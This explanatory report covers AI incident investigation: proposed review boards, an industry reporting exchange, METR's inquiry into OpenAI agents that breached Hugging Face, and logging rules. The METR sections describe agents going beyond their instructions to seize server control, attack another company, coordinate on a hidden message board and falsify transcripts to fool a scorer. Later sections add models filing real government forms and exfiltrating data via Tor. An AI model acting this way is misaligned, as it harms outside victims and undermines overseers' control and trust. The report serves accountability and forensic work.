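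On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, DHS issued a memo dismissing the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. This ended the Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign against American telephone companies and one of the worst known intrusions into US telecommunications. The Board never published a report on it.

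Nothing seems to have replaced the Board by early December 2026. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that the White House was adding cyber experts and reorganising their work, and that CISA planned to hire 200 people for critical posts and at least 400 more later. The plans it describes do not include a review board.

### Two bills in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act. Under the bill, the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could subpoena witnesses and evidence but could not regulate anyone, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, reports that the board would also examine near misses, weaknesses common to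 a whole sector, and oversight failures by regulators. Organisations and individuals could report near misses voluntarily and anonymously.

The bill responds to the 2026 attacks. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, it is meant to cover models that escape a test environment and reach live systems on the internet. Critics object that AI companies run most investigations of their own incidents.

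Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a rival bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that it would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with no power to enforce anything or assign liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases and take a majority vote before opening one. Those rules address the complaints about the Lapsus$ review fairly well. Neither article mentions subpoenas, although the bill includes rules on access to information.

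Placing the board inside CISA is a mistake, for much the same reason that Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. CISA helps defend federal networks, so its own board might have to criticise it after a serious federal hack. The president can also remove the officials above such a board whenever he likes. In November 2026 Trump removed his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and told reporters he "didn't think that person was good enough".

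Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Markey's chances should improve, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who are already promising to investigate technology companies. Congressional committees can issue their own subpoenas, which may make a new board seem less urgent. But they rarely have staff who can read thousands of agent transcripts, and their members have to consider their parties and elections.

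### The industry's exchange

A month before Markey's proposal, technology companies put forward a quite different one. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors to the draft came from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, warn the organisations affected, and jointly analyse what went wrong. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) stresses learning over blame and says that no single company or part of the industry should control the findings.

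The draft is more specific about the technical work than the descriptions of either bill. Reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, the environment it ran in, how it was monitored and who operated it. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have deadlines for sharing information, such as 72 hours to notify customers. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", a phrase that Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes from the draft.

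The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers confidentially report mistakes and close calls. The comparison suits near misses, but federal rules exclude accidents and crimes from that system's protections, and the NTSB investigates the accidents. SAFE would therefore copy aviation's confidential reporting without its public accident investigations.

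Voluntary reporting also tends to leave gaps. CSET found that in American healthcare it left some incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare. A company with an embarrassing incident has the least reason to join or stay in SAFE.

### How the designs compare

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's board | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | The Secretary of Homeland Security chose the members, who kept their other jobs | The president appoints five members and the Senate confirms them | Companies and other members run it, with no single vendor in control |
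| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoenas | None |
| Scope | Significant cyber incidents | Major cyber incidents, near misses and wider weaknesses | AI security incidents and near misses |
| Publication | Public reports, with many anonymous sources | Public findings and recommendations | Public guidance drawn from confidential reports |
| Attribution | Part of the background, mostly from other agencies and companies | Not a separate task, but a full account of an AI attack would need it | Outside its purpose |

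None of these bodies has attribution as its main job. This matters less for an ordinary hack. The Board didn't need to know which person at Storm-0558 had used a key to explain that Microsoft had failed to retire it. With an AI agent, the attacker is itself a product that someone built, tested and failed to contain. Herr's advice to investigate failed systems instead of hackers therefore doesn't work here, because the agent is both. An investigator could write a good report on Hugging Face's passwords without usefully explaining why a model went looking for them. The law should probably name the five questions of attribution, so that a board can't fulfill its mandate by investigating only half the incident.

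The definition of an incident could also exclude important cases. SC Media describes the Markey bill as covering attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, while ExecutiveGov says it also covers other systems and only emphasises critical infrastructure. On the narrower reading, someone would first have to argue that a site for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure. The same difficulty arises with foreign victims. Around the time of the bill, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal that Australia's social services agency uses. Another 2026 bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), and the July attack began in that kind of test.

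### What each would have done in July 2026

The Cyber Safety Review Board would probably not have met in the five days before OpenAI named its own models as the attackers. If DHS had asked it to investigate and it had worked as quickly as it did on the Microsoft review, its report would have come out in early 2027. OpenAI would probably have cooperated, as it did with METR. The Board could also have invited Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal to give evidence, and compared OpenAI's precautions with those of other developers. But OpenAI could still have refused to provide the training data and staff interviews that METR had wanted.

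The legal protections that DHS drafted in 2023 would have worked poorly for the July attack. DHS assumed that a company helping the Board was a victim, or at least not the attacker, so the draft let prosecutors use submitted information against anyone suspected of committing the incident. In July, the company with the most information was also the one whose system had carried out the attack, so it would have had reason to limit what it told the Board. A new board for AI incidents would need to decide how much a developer can disclose about its own model without giving prosecutors evidence against the developer.

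SAFE would have changed little between the two companies. OpenAI announced the connection the day after finding it, well inside a 72-hour deadline. SAFE might have helped other platforms by sending them detection rules for the same behaviour. But if OpenAI had preferred to report confidentially, the public might have received the detection rules without learning whose models they were for.

Markey's board could have set its own questions and required OpenAI's staff to answer them. These powers would have mattered most if OpenAI had not discovered its link to the attack, or had discovered it and kept quiet. But the board would have needed to know whom to subpoena. It could have demanded a search of OpenAI's records for the stolen credentials because Hugging Face had come across an OpenAI hostname. Without that hostname, the board would have had to send the same demand to every large developer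 and cloud host, most of which had nothing to do with the attack and would have objected to searching their customers' logs.

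## What outside investigators learned from the 2026 agent attacks

No law gave safety investigators access to OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI invited three outside researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37.

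### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. To analyze its log of the intruder's actions, the company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because a defender who submits real attack commands for analysis looks much like an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Within hours the company had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and it had separated the real damage from decoys.

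Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, later drew a conclusion about motive too. He said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, Fortune reported. The commands may well fit that description, but they would also fit careful spying.

OpenAI had its own evidence much earlier. In May, agents in training began to leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. OpenAI reports that an alert on 27 June led its responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the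 server, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but by the following evening the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. OpenAI says it still saw no connection on 19 July, when an alert led it to agents breaking into its own infrastructure. The two companies' evidence was matched a day later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. It reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials that OpenAI had found.

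The discovery was partly luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might never have opened the files that exposed them.

### What the agreement covered

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post on investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

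The agreement left out three other topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so no outsider examined the 27 June decision to let the test continue. The public knows about that decision because OpenAI disclosed it.

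This selection somewhat favours OpenAI, because asking about the test invites the answer that the test was at fault, while asking about wider patterns might have turned up the same behaviour elsewhere. METR's answer about the test is still well supported. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to obtain a piece of secret data, called a "flag". The ExploitGym paper estimates that around 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

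OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June, when it says agents first gained administrator control of the package server, to 13 July, the last serious activity against Hugging Face. In practice, coverage began on 7 July, because METR saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced. The earlier messages disappeared with the old server, though a copy may exist because OpenAI writes that it preserved that server's storage. For the period before 7 July, METR had only OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

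The end date excluded the break-in at OpenAI itself. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI says this model came from the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different later training. That episode may be more informative than the attack on Hugging Face about whether the behaviour was peculiar to one experimental model.

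### Six days on site

By the end, the three investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up to share, so the board held just over 70,000 messages and files in total. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

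The original plan was a single visit of two days. If they had kept to it, the report would have been much weaker.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then some 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence, since they did not know how complete the data were |
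| 5–6 August | More time with the same transcripts, and answers about how staff had selected them | How the agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of message they sent, but from a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple text search, some of which they already had | A nearly complete chronology, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts |

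To measure how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, METR drew messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. After the second visit, it could do this for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI did the same with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then put together the larger set of transcripts, with which METR traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a particular agent. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, so METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

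OpenAI's staff had built the earlier set by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Such a search is a sensible way to start repairing a breach, but it explains the breach poorly because it can miss the agents that spent days preparing for the intrusion without touching Hugging Face. An investigator should therefore be able to specify the search and to test the result as METR did.

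Some gaps remained after the third visit. The investigators had to request data and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. METR estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 test cases, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The method is least reliable where an agent rarely saw the time.

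METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. It thinks an outside process probably killed them. Someone with direct access to OpenAI's job records might have found out whether this happened because of a routine limit or a person's decision.

### Which agents acted, and on whose instructions

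METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To Hugging Face, it had looked like one campaign by one agent framework. The attack began on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. On 10 July another agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the agents already established on the board took part. METR relied partly on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts for the technical details of the break-in.

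METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, and cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. These figures depend on OpenAI's records of which model produced which transcript. METR's report names the model but does not specify a checkpoint. Running the model again could have helped check the records, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

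OpenAI's researchers launched the tens of thousands of agents with instructions to use only the specified flaw, and told them that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. So nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and doing so went against their instructions.

Once on the message board, the agents also received assignments from one another. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE plus a suffix that OpenAI redacted, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they complied.

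It is hard to say whether such an assignment counts as an instruction, manipulation or part of the system's own choice. For a single agent, it resembles the planted email in the courier's portal case, since the sender had no authority to give orders. But the sender was usually another copy of the same model in the same test, so for the group as a whole the order did not come from outside. The evidence supports looking at the group, since only 25 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour gave an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons.

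METR's seven questions did not include whether an outsider had steered the agents. But in the tracing exercise, 99 of the 100 sampled messages led back to OpenAI's own agents, so it is very unlikely that an outsider was running the attack through the board. Tracing the sample would not reveal a single planted message, or a misleading page that an agent read on the open internet.

### Why the agents attacked

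Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't use this method because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI had no such check, so the computed flags would have passed. Nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's logs that much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to fool this nonexistent scorer.

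The evidence on motive is less clear than the main finding. An AI system labelled the reasons that appeared in the same 100 agents' transcripts, allowing several per agent. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents wanted the answers, was therefore partly right but left out their interest in the scorer.

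There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what agents did. One wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

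These chains of thought deserve more trust than most. They match what the agents did and what the agents told each other on the board. The agents tried hard to disguise their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. METR isn't sure why they believed this, but a model has less reason to write misleading thoughts if it expects nobody to read them.

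The evidence suggests that the attack was the model's own choice, though only in the sense that it chose the means. Its instructions ruled the attack out, and the faulty test created a motive to cheat but did not require breaking into another company. OpenAI's language has moved towards this view. In July it described the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". By 26 August, it was describing their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and so no longer attributes it solely to a leaky test environment.

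It is still unclear how training led to this, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model. OpenAI did report that it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while the spring's unintended message board and internet access were available. The model may therefore have learned that looking for such a board is useful. Researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Testing this explanation would require the training records and probably several earlier checkpoints, which no outsider has reported having.

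### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, just over 7%, contain entries that the agents falsified. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since the search missed at least one case that METR already knew about. Every case that METR found was a small and obvious test, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

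METR thinks it unlikely that a larger falsification went unnoticed, because going from crude tests to tampering that hides its own traces is a big step, and it would expect to have seen attempts somewhere in between. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same transcripts whose accuracy is in question. Hugging Face's log would be a better check, since a different company recorded it. Investigators could compare the commands in OpenAI's transcripts with those that arrived at Hugging Face and examine any large discrepancy. METR does not describe such a comparison.

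Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had administrator rights over its server by 19 July. METR saw agents try this earlier and fail, and it saw little reason for them to do it. But it had no transcripts from the break-in at OpenAI, so it could not rule out later changes.

Readers also have to trust that OpenAI did not alter the transcripts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted them, and METR noticed no sign that it had. METR's report mentions no technical check that could have confirmed this, such as the fingerprints that tamper-evident logs produce. Some of the agents did add a check to their own messages. They began signing them on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another. METR counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents and used software to verify the signatures.

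### AI systems as analysts

Many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is about as long as several novels. Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

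The team first met the same obstacle as Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking got in the way until OpenAI provided a version without them. The more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models under investigation. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that the model lied in its analysis, perhaps because it was willing to cooperate with the agents it was reading about. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

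It did notice ordinary mistakes. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the act.

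The message count comes mostly from fixed text rules, which another team could rerun, but the figure of 700 attackers and the percentages on motive come from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements about what each agent was doing. METR checked samples by hand but says that in practice it had to defer substantially to the model.

An investigator could reduce the risk by having a second model, from an unrelated developer, repeat the most important searches. A company will not want to send its transcripts to a competitor's servers, but it could run a freely available model on machines it controls, as Hugging Face did. People could also read a few randomly chosen transcripts from start to finish to learn how often the software misses something important, though neither precaution would have been easy to take in six days.

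### OpenAI's right to redact

The agreement let METR describe its scope and terms in general. Beyond that, OpenAI could remove any information not already public. This is nearly the reverse of the NTSB's rule on trade secrets, which gives the agency the final decision on disclosure.

METR's main protection was a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the text acknowledge it, METR could have withheld or changed the statement. But the statement only covers what mattered to METR's conclusions. Details of how OpenAI trained the research model could be irrelevant to the seven agreed questions and still be vital to someone who wants to know where the behaviour came from.

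METR estimated how much of the agents' activity was lost when their containers, the closed environments they ran in, reset to an earlier state. Its method gave 7.5%. METR believes the real figure is lower, around 3 to 4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot check the lower figure. This particular figure matters little, but the same could happen with a figure used to decide who was at fault.

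OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred, and the published version paraphrases some of the others. Readers who doubt a paraphrase can't check it against the original words, which matter a great deal in a dispute about intent. Both sides in the EgyptAir 990 dispute could at least replay the same recording.

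OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR responded by making corrections and changing the structure, emphasis and tone in places. In a footnote, METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its claims and conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different without those considerations.

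The result does not look like a whitewash. METR revised OpenAI's public explanation of the motive, reported that hundreds of agents had knowingly gone beyond their task, and described the weaknesses of its own evidence at length. Still, an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next case has a conflict of interest in this one, even if nobody pays for the work. The NTSB does not have this conflict with Boeing because it does not need an invitation to investigate.

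### The case for early access

The strongest argument for METR's approach is speed. The team was at work nine days after OpenAI made the connection, while the company's own inquiry was still under way and its engineers remembered what they had done. A new statutory body might have needed that long to establish its jurisdiction. OpenAI also gave more than it had first promised, whereas a company answering a subpoena might have delivered only what the subpoena listed. OpenAI extended the team's time from two days to six, raised the team's rate limit on its models tenfold, and confirmed with its own test that the first transcripts were badly incomplete.

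But the company decides whether to invite outside investigators and whom to invite, and it can refuse when the facts are more embarrassing or a lawsuit is likely. OpenAI also had help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike, and its report says the outside experts were retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often use that arrangement to keep expert work confidential if a case goes to court.

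Voluntary and compulsory access could work in sequence. Researchers like METR's would investigate in the first days, on whatever terms they can get, provided the company preserves everything they see and everything they request but do not receive. A body with legal powers could later obtain the unredacted material and pursue the questions the first agreement excluded. In the July case, it could start with METR's private report to OpenAI, the storage of the old package server, and the transcripts from 19 July.

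## What would have to be recorded before an incident

METR had to estimate when individual actions in the July attack happened because OpenAI's transcripts did not include those times. Even with a subpoena, investigators can obtain only records that exist, so any rule on what to record has to be in force before the incident.

### The minimum record

In the earlier example, the furniture shop's agent found a password in old email and logged in to the courier's staff portal. If the courier complained ten weeks later, then to find out whether the employee, a software fault, a planted email or the model itself caused the login, an investigator would need at least the following.

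| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier | Which saved version of the model ran |
| The model's full input and output, including its written reasoning | Whether something the model read prompted the login |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Whether the login was a likely response or a rare one |
| System prompt and list of tools | What standing instructions the agent had, and what it was able to do |
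| Every tool call and its result, including refused calls | What the agent did, and what it tried to do |
| Credentials used, and how the agent got them | Whether the agent had permission |
| Parent and child agents | Whether another agent assigned the work |
| The person or process that launched the run | Who set the agent going |
| Synchronised time | Which event came first, when several companies hold the records |
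| Changes to the logging itself | Whether a gap came from a full disk or from somebody's decision |

Most of this list follows Ezell and colleagues, who want developers and deployers to store complete inputs and outputs by default, including those of scaffolding such as the filters that check a model's requests. The July attack is a reason to also record parent agents and changes to the logging.

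The recorded input has to be the exact text the model received. A link to the courier's tracking page would be useless once the page changed, and a person who plants an instruction on a website can usually remove it. Ezell and colleagues would also record the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, for example the contents of a shopping cart.

The sampling settings matter because the next word is chosen partly by chance. The model gives each candidate word a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a word at random. The probability of a candidate with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. As a simplified example that treats whole actions as single words, suppose that after the blank tracking page the model scores "tell the employee" at 2 and "search the email" at 1. At a temperature of 1 it will search the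 email about 27% of the time, and at 0.5 about 12%. An investigator who reruns the case at the wrong temperature could badly misjudge how typical the behaviour was.

The seed is the number that starts the random draws. In principle it lets an investigator repeat the same draws, but small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can still change a word, and the rest of the run may then go differently. The difficulty of reproducing an incident was one of the forensic problems in a 2026 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop report, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The record therefore has to be usable even if nobody can replay the run exactly.

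Records of credential use need more detail than the courier's own log, which shows only that someone used a staff account. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* argues that every agent should have its own identity, a named owner and a record of who approved it, because shared accounts make attribution difficult. It also recommends that separate software make and record each permission decision, so that investigators need not rely on the model's reasoning. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* adds a record of who delegated authority to whom.

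A field for parent and child agents would record the official hierarchy, in which one agent starts others as helpers. It would have missed most of the hierarchy in July, when the agents assigned each other work on their message board. Investigators would still have to read the messages to find those relationships.

For a test, the record should also include the task and how the software scored it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists task descriptions and scores among the things a log can contain. These details were central to the July attack, because the agents were trying to fool a transcript check that OpenAI did not have.

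Even a complete log can fail in practice. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes CISA's Logging Reference Architecture, a guide published in August that includes warnings about data that arrive too late, lack key details or have unreliable timestamps. The guide also covers whether an organisation can detect that its logging has degraded. For an AI agent, a simple check could be a signal every minute, sent to a machine the agent can't reach, showing that the log is still running, plus an entry whenever someone changes what the log covers.

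The systems the agent visits should keep their own logs too. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and checking it against the receiving system's log. Security companies have an interest in selling such logs, but the advice is sound because the shop's agent could falsify its transcript without changing the courier's login records.

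### Tests and training runs

A recording rule that covered only products would have missed the July attack, which began in an internal test. It would also have missed stranger incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

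The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The author's own tally is above 80. A rate can't be calculated from either number because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs there were.

Agents in tests often have weaker safeguards than products do, partly because the developer wants to learn what the model can do without them. They also leave fewer independent records, because the developer of an internal test holds all the evidence except what the victim and other outside services logged. When a customer's agent misbehaves, the customer usually holds some of the evidence too.

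Training raises a further problem because the model keeps changing. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software adjusts its weights according to the results, often many times a day, so the version that broke a rule in the morning may no longer exist by the afternoon. The log therefore has to record the training step at which the model acted, and the developer has to save checkpoints (copies of the weights) often enough to recover something close to that version.

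### How a victim could trace an agent

Better records at the developer will not help a victim who does not know which developer to contact. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia did not hear about it until 10 September. If the agent had carried a label identifying its developer, the agency could have contacted OpenAI itself.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses agent identifiers, which are labels that carry information about an agent and let outside parties recognise it. In the simplest version, each request to a website would include a run number and the developer's contact address. Anyone could copy such a label, so the developer would also have to sign it by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The courier could then report the run number and the time, and the developer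 could look up the run. The courier could not learn anything about the shop or its employee from the number alone, so the label need not expose the user.

Websites have little reason to ask for agents' labels unless labels are common, and developers have little reason to add them unless websites ask. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that tool providers could limit some services to agents with identifiers. That might work for a payment service or a courier's portal, where users already have accounts, but it would not work for an ordinary web page, where an unlabelled agent looks much like a person using a browser.

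The developer's network equipment should attach the label, because an agent could remove a label it attached itself. But if an agent escapes onto the internet by another route, as the July agents did, its traffic won't carry the label. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent created fake identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, and data left the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Infosecurity Magazine article reports that the institute contained the incident within an hour because its monitoring detected the unusual traffic.

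Identifiers would therefore help most with ordinary mistakes by agents on authorised connections, such as the mistake in the courier's portal. To trace an escape, a developer would need to log every outgoing connection and every credential its agents access, and search those logs when a victim publishes an address or a stolen key.

### How much storage this would take

The text of the record takes little storage space. If 30,000 agents run around the clock, about the scale of a very large internal test, and each writes 50 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token, together they write 30,000 × 50 × 4 bytes, or 6 MB, every second.

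The table compares this with storing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Researchers study them for signs of what a model was doing beyond what it wrote. The table assumes 2 MB per token, as a model would produce if it had 100 layers that each output 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes.

| | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 4 bytes | 2 MB |
| Per second | 6 MB | 3 TB |
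| Per day | about 520 GB | about 260,000 TB |
| In six months | about 95 TB | about 47 million TB |

Four large hard drives could hold 95 TB. Cloud storage for it would cost about $1,900 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Those agents' output would sell for around $19 million a month, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens.

This total leaves out what the agents read. If they read ten times as much as they write, it rises to just over 1,000 TB, provided the software stores each new passage only once. A model rereads its earlier text at every step, so a log that recorded each rereading could contain the same email thousands of times. Saving one 200 KB screenshot per agent every ten seconds would add about 9,500 TB in six months, so developers might reasonably compress screenshots or keep fewer.

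Storing 3 TB of activations a second is impractical, but investigators can recompute them from the saved weights and the exact text by running the few relevant transcripts through the model again. They don't need the sampling seed, because the text is already known. The results may differ slightly from the original activations if the hardware or software has changed.

Recomputing only works if the weights have been saved. A model with an assumed trillion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 2 TB per checkpoint. Saving one every hour of training for six months would take about 8,800 TB, nearly a hundred times as much as the agents' writing. Daily saves would take about 370 TB, but the nearest checkpoint could be up to half a day of training away from the one that acted. A sensible rule might require daily saves, plus extra ones whenever an alert goes off.

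Logging has costs beyond hardware, as US federal agencies have learned. Several agencies lacked the logs they needed to investigate the SolarWinds hack, and in 2021 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to keep much more. Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* puts the old baseline for priority logs at 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cheaper "cold" storage. In May 2026 OMB cut this to six months of searchable data and 12 months of retrievable data. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that OMB had found keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

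CISA recommends tiered retention. Recent logs stay searchable for daily monitoring, older ones move to cheaper storage from which analysts can retrieve them, and logs that may become evidence go into storage where nobody can alter them. For AI agents, a developer might keep a few weeks of transcripts searchable, compress the rest, and lock against changes any that relate to an alert or a complaint. Ezell and colleagues propose something similar, with longer storage for agents that handle money or can make purchases.

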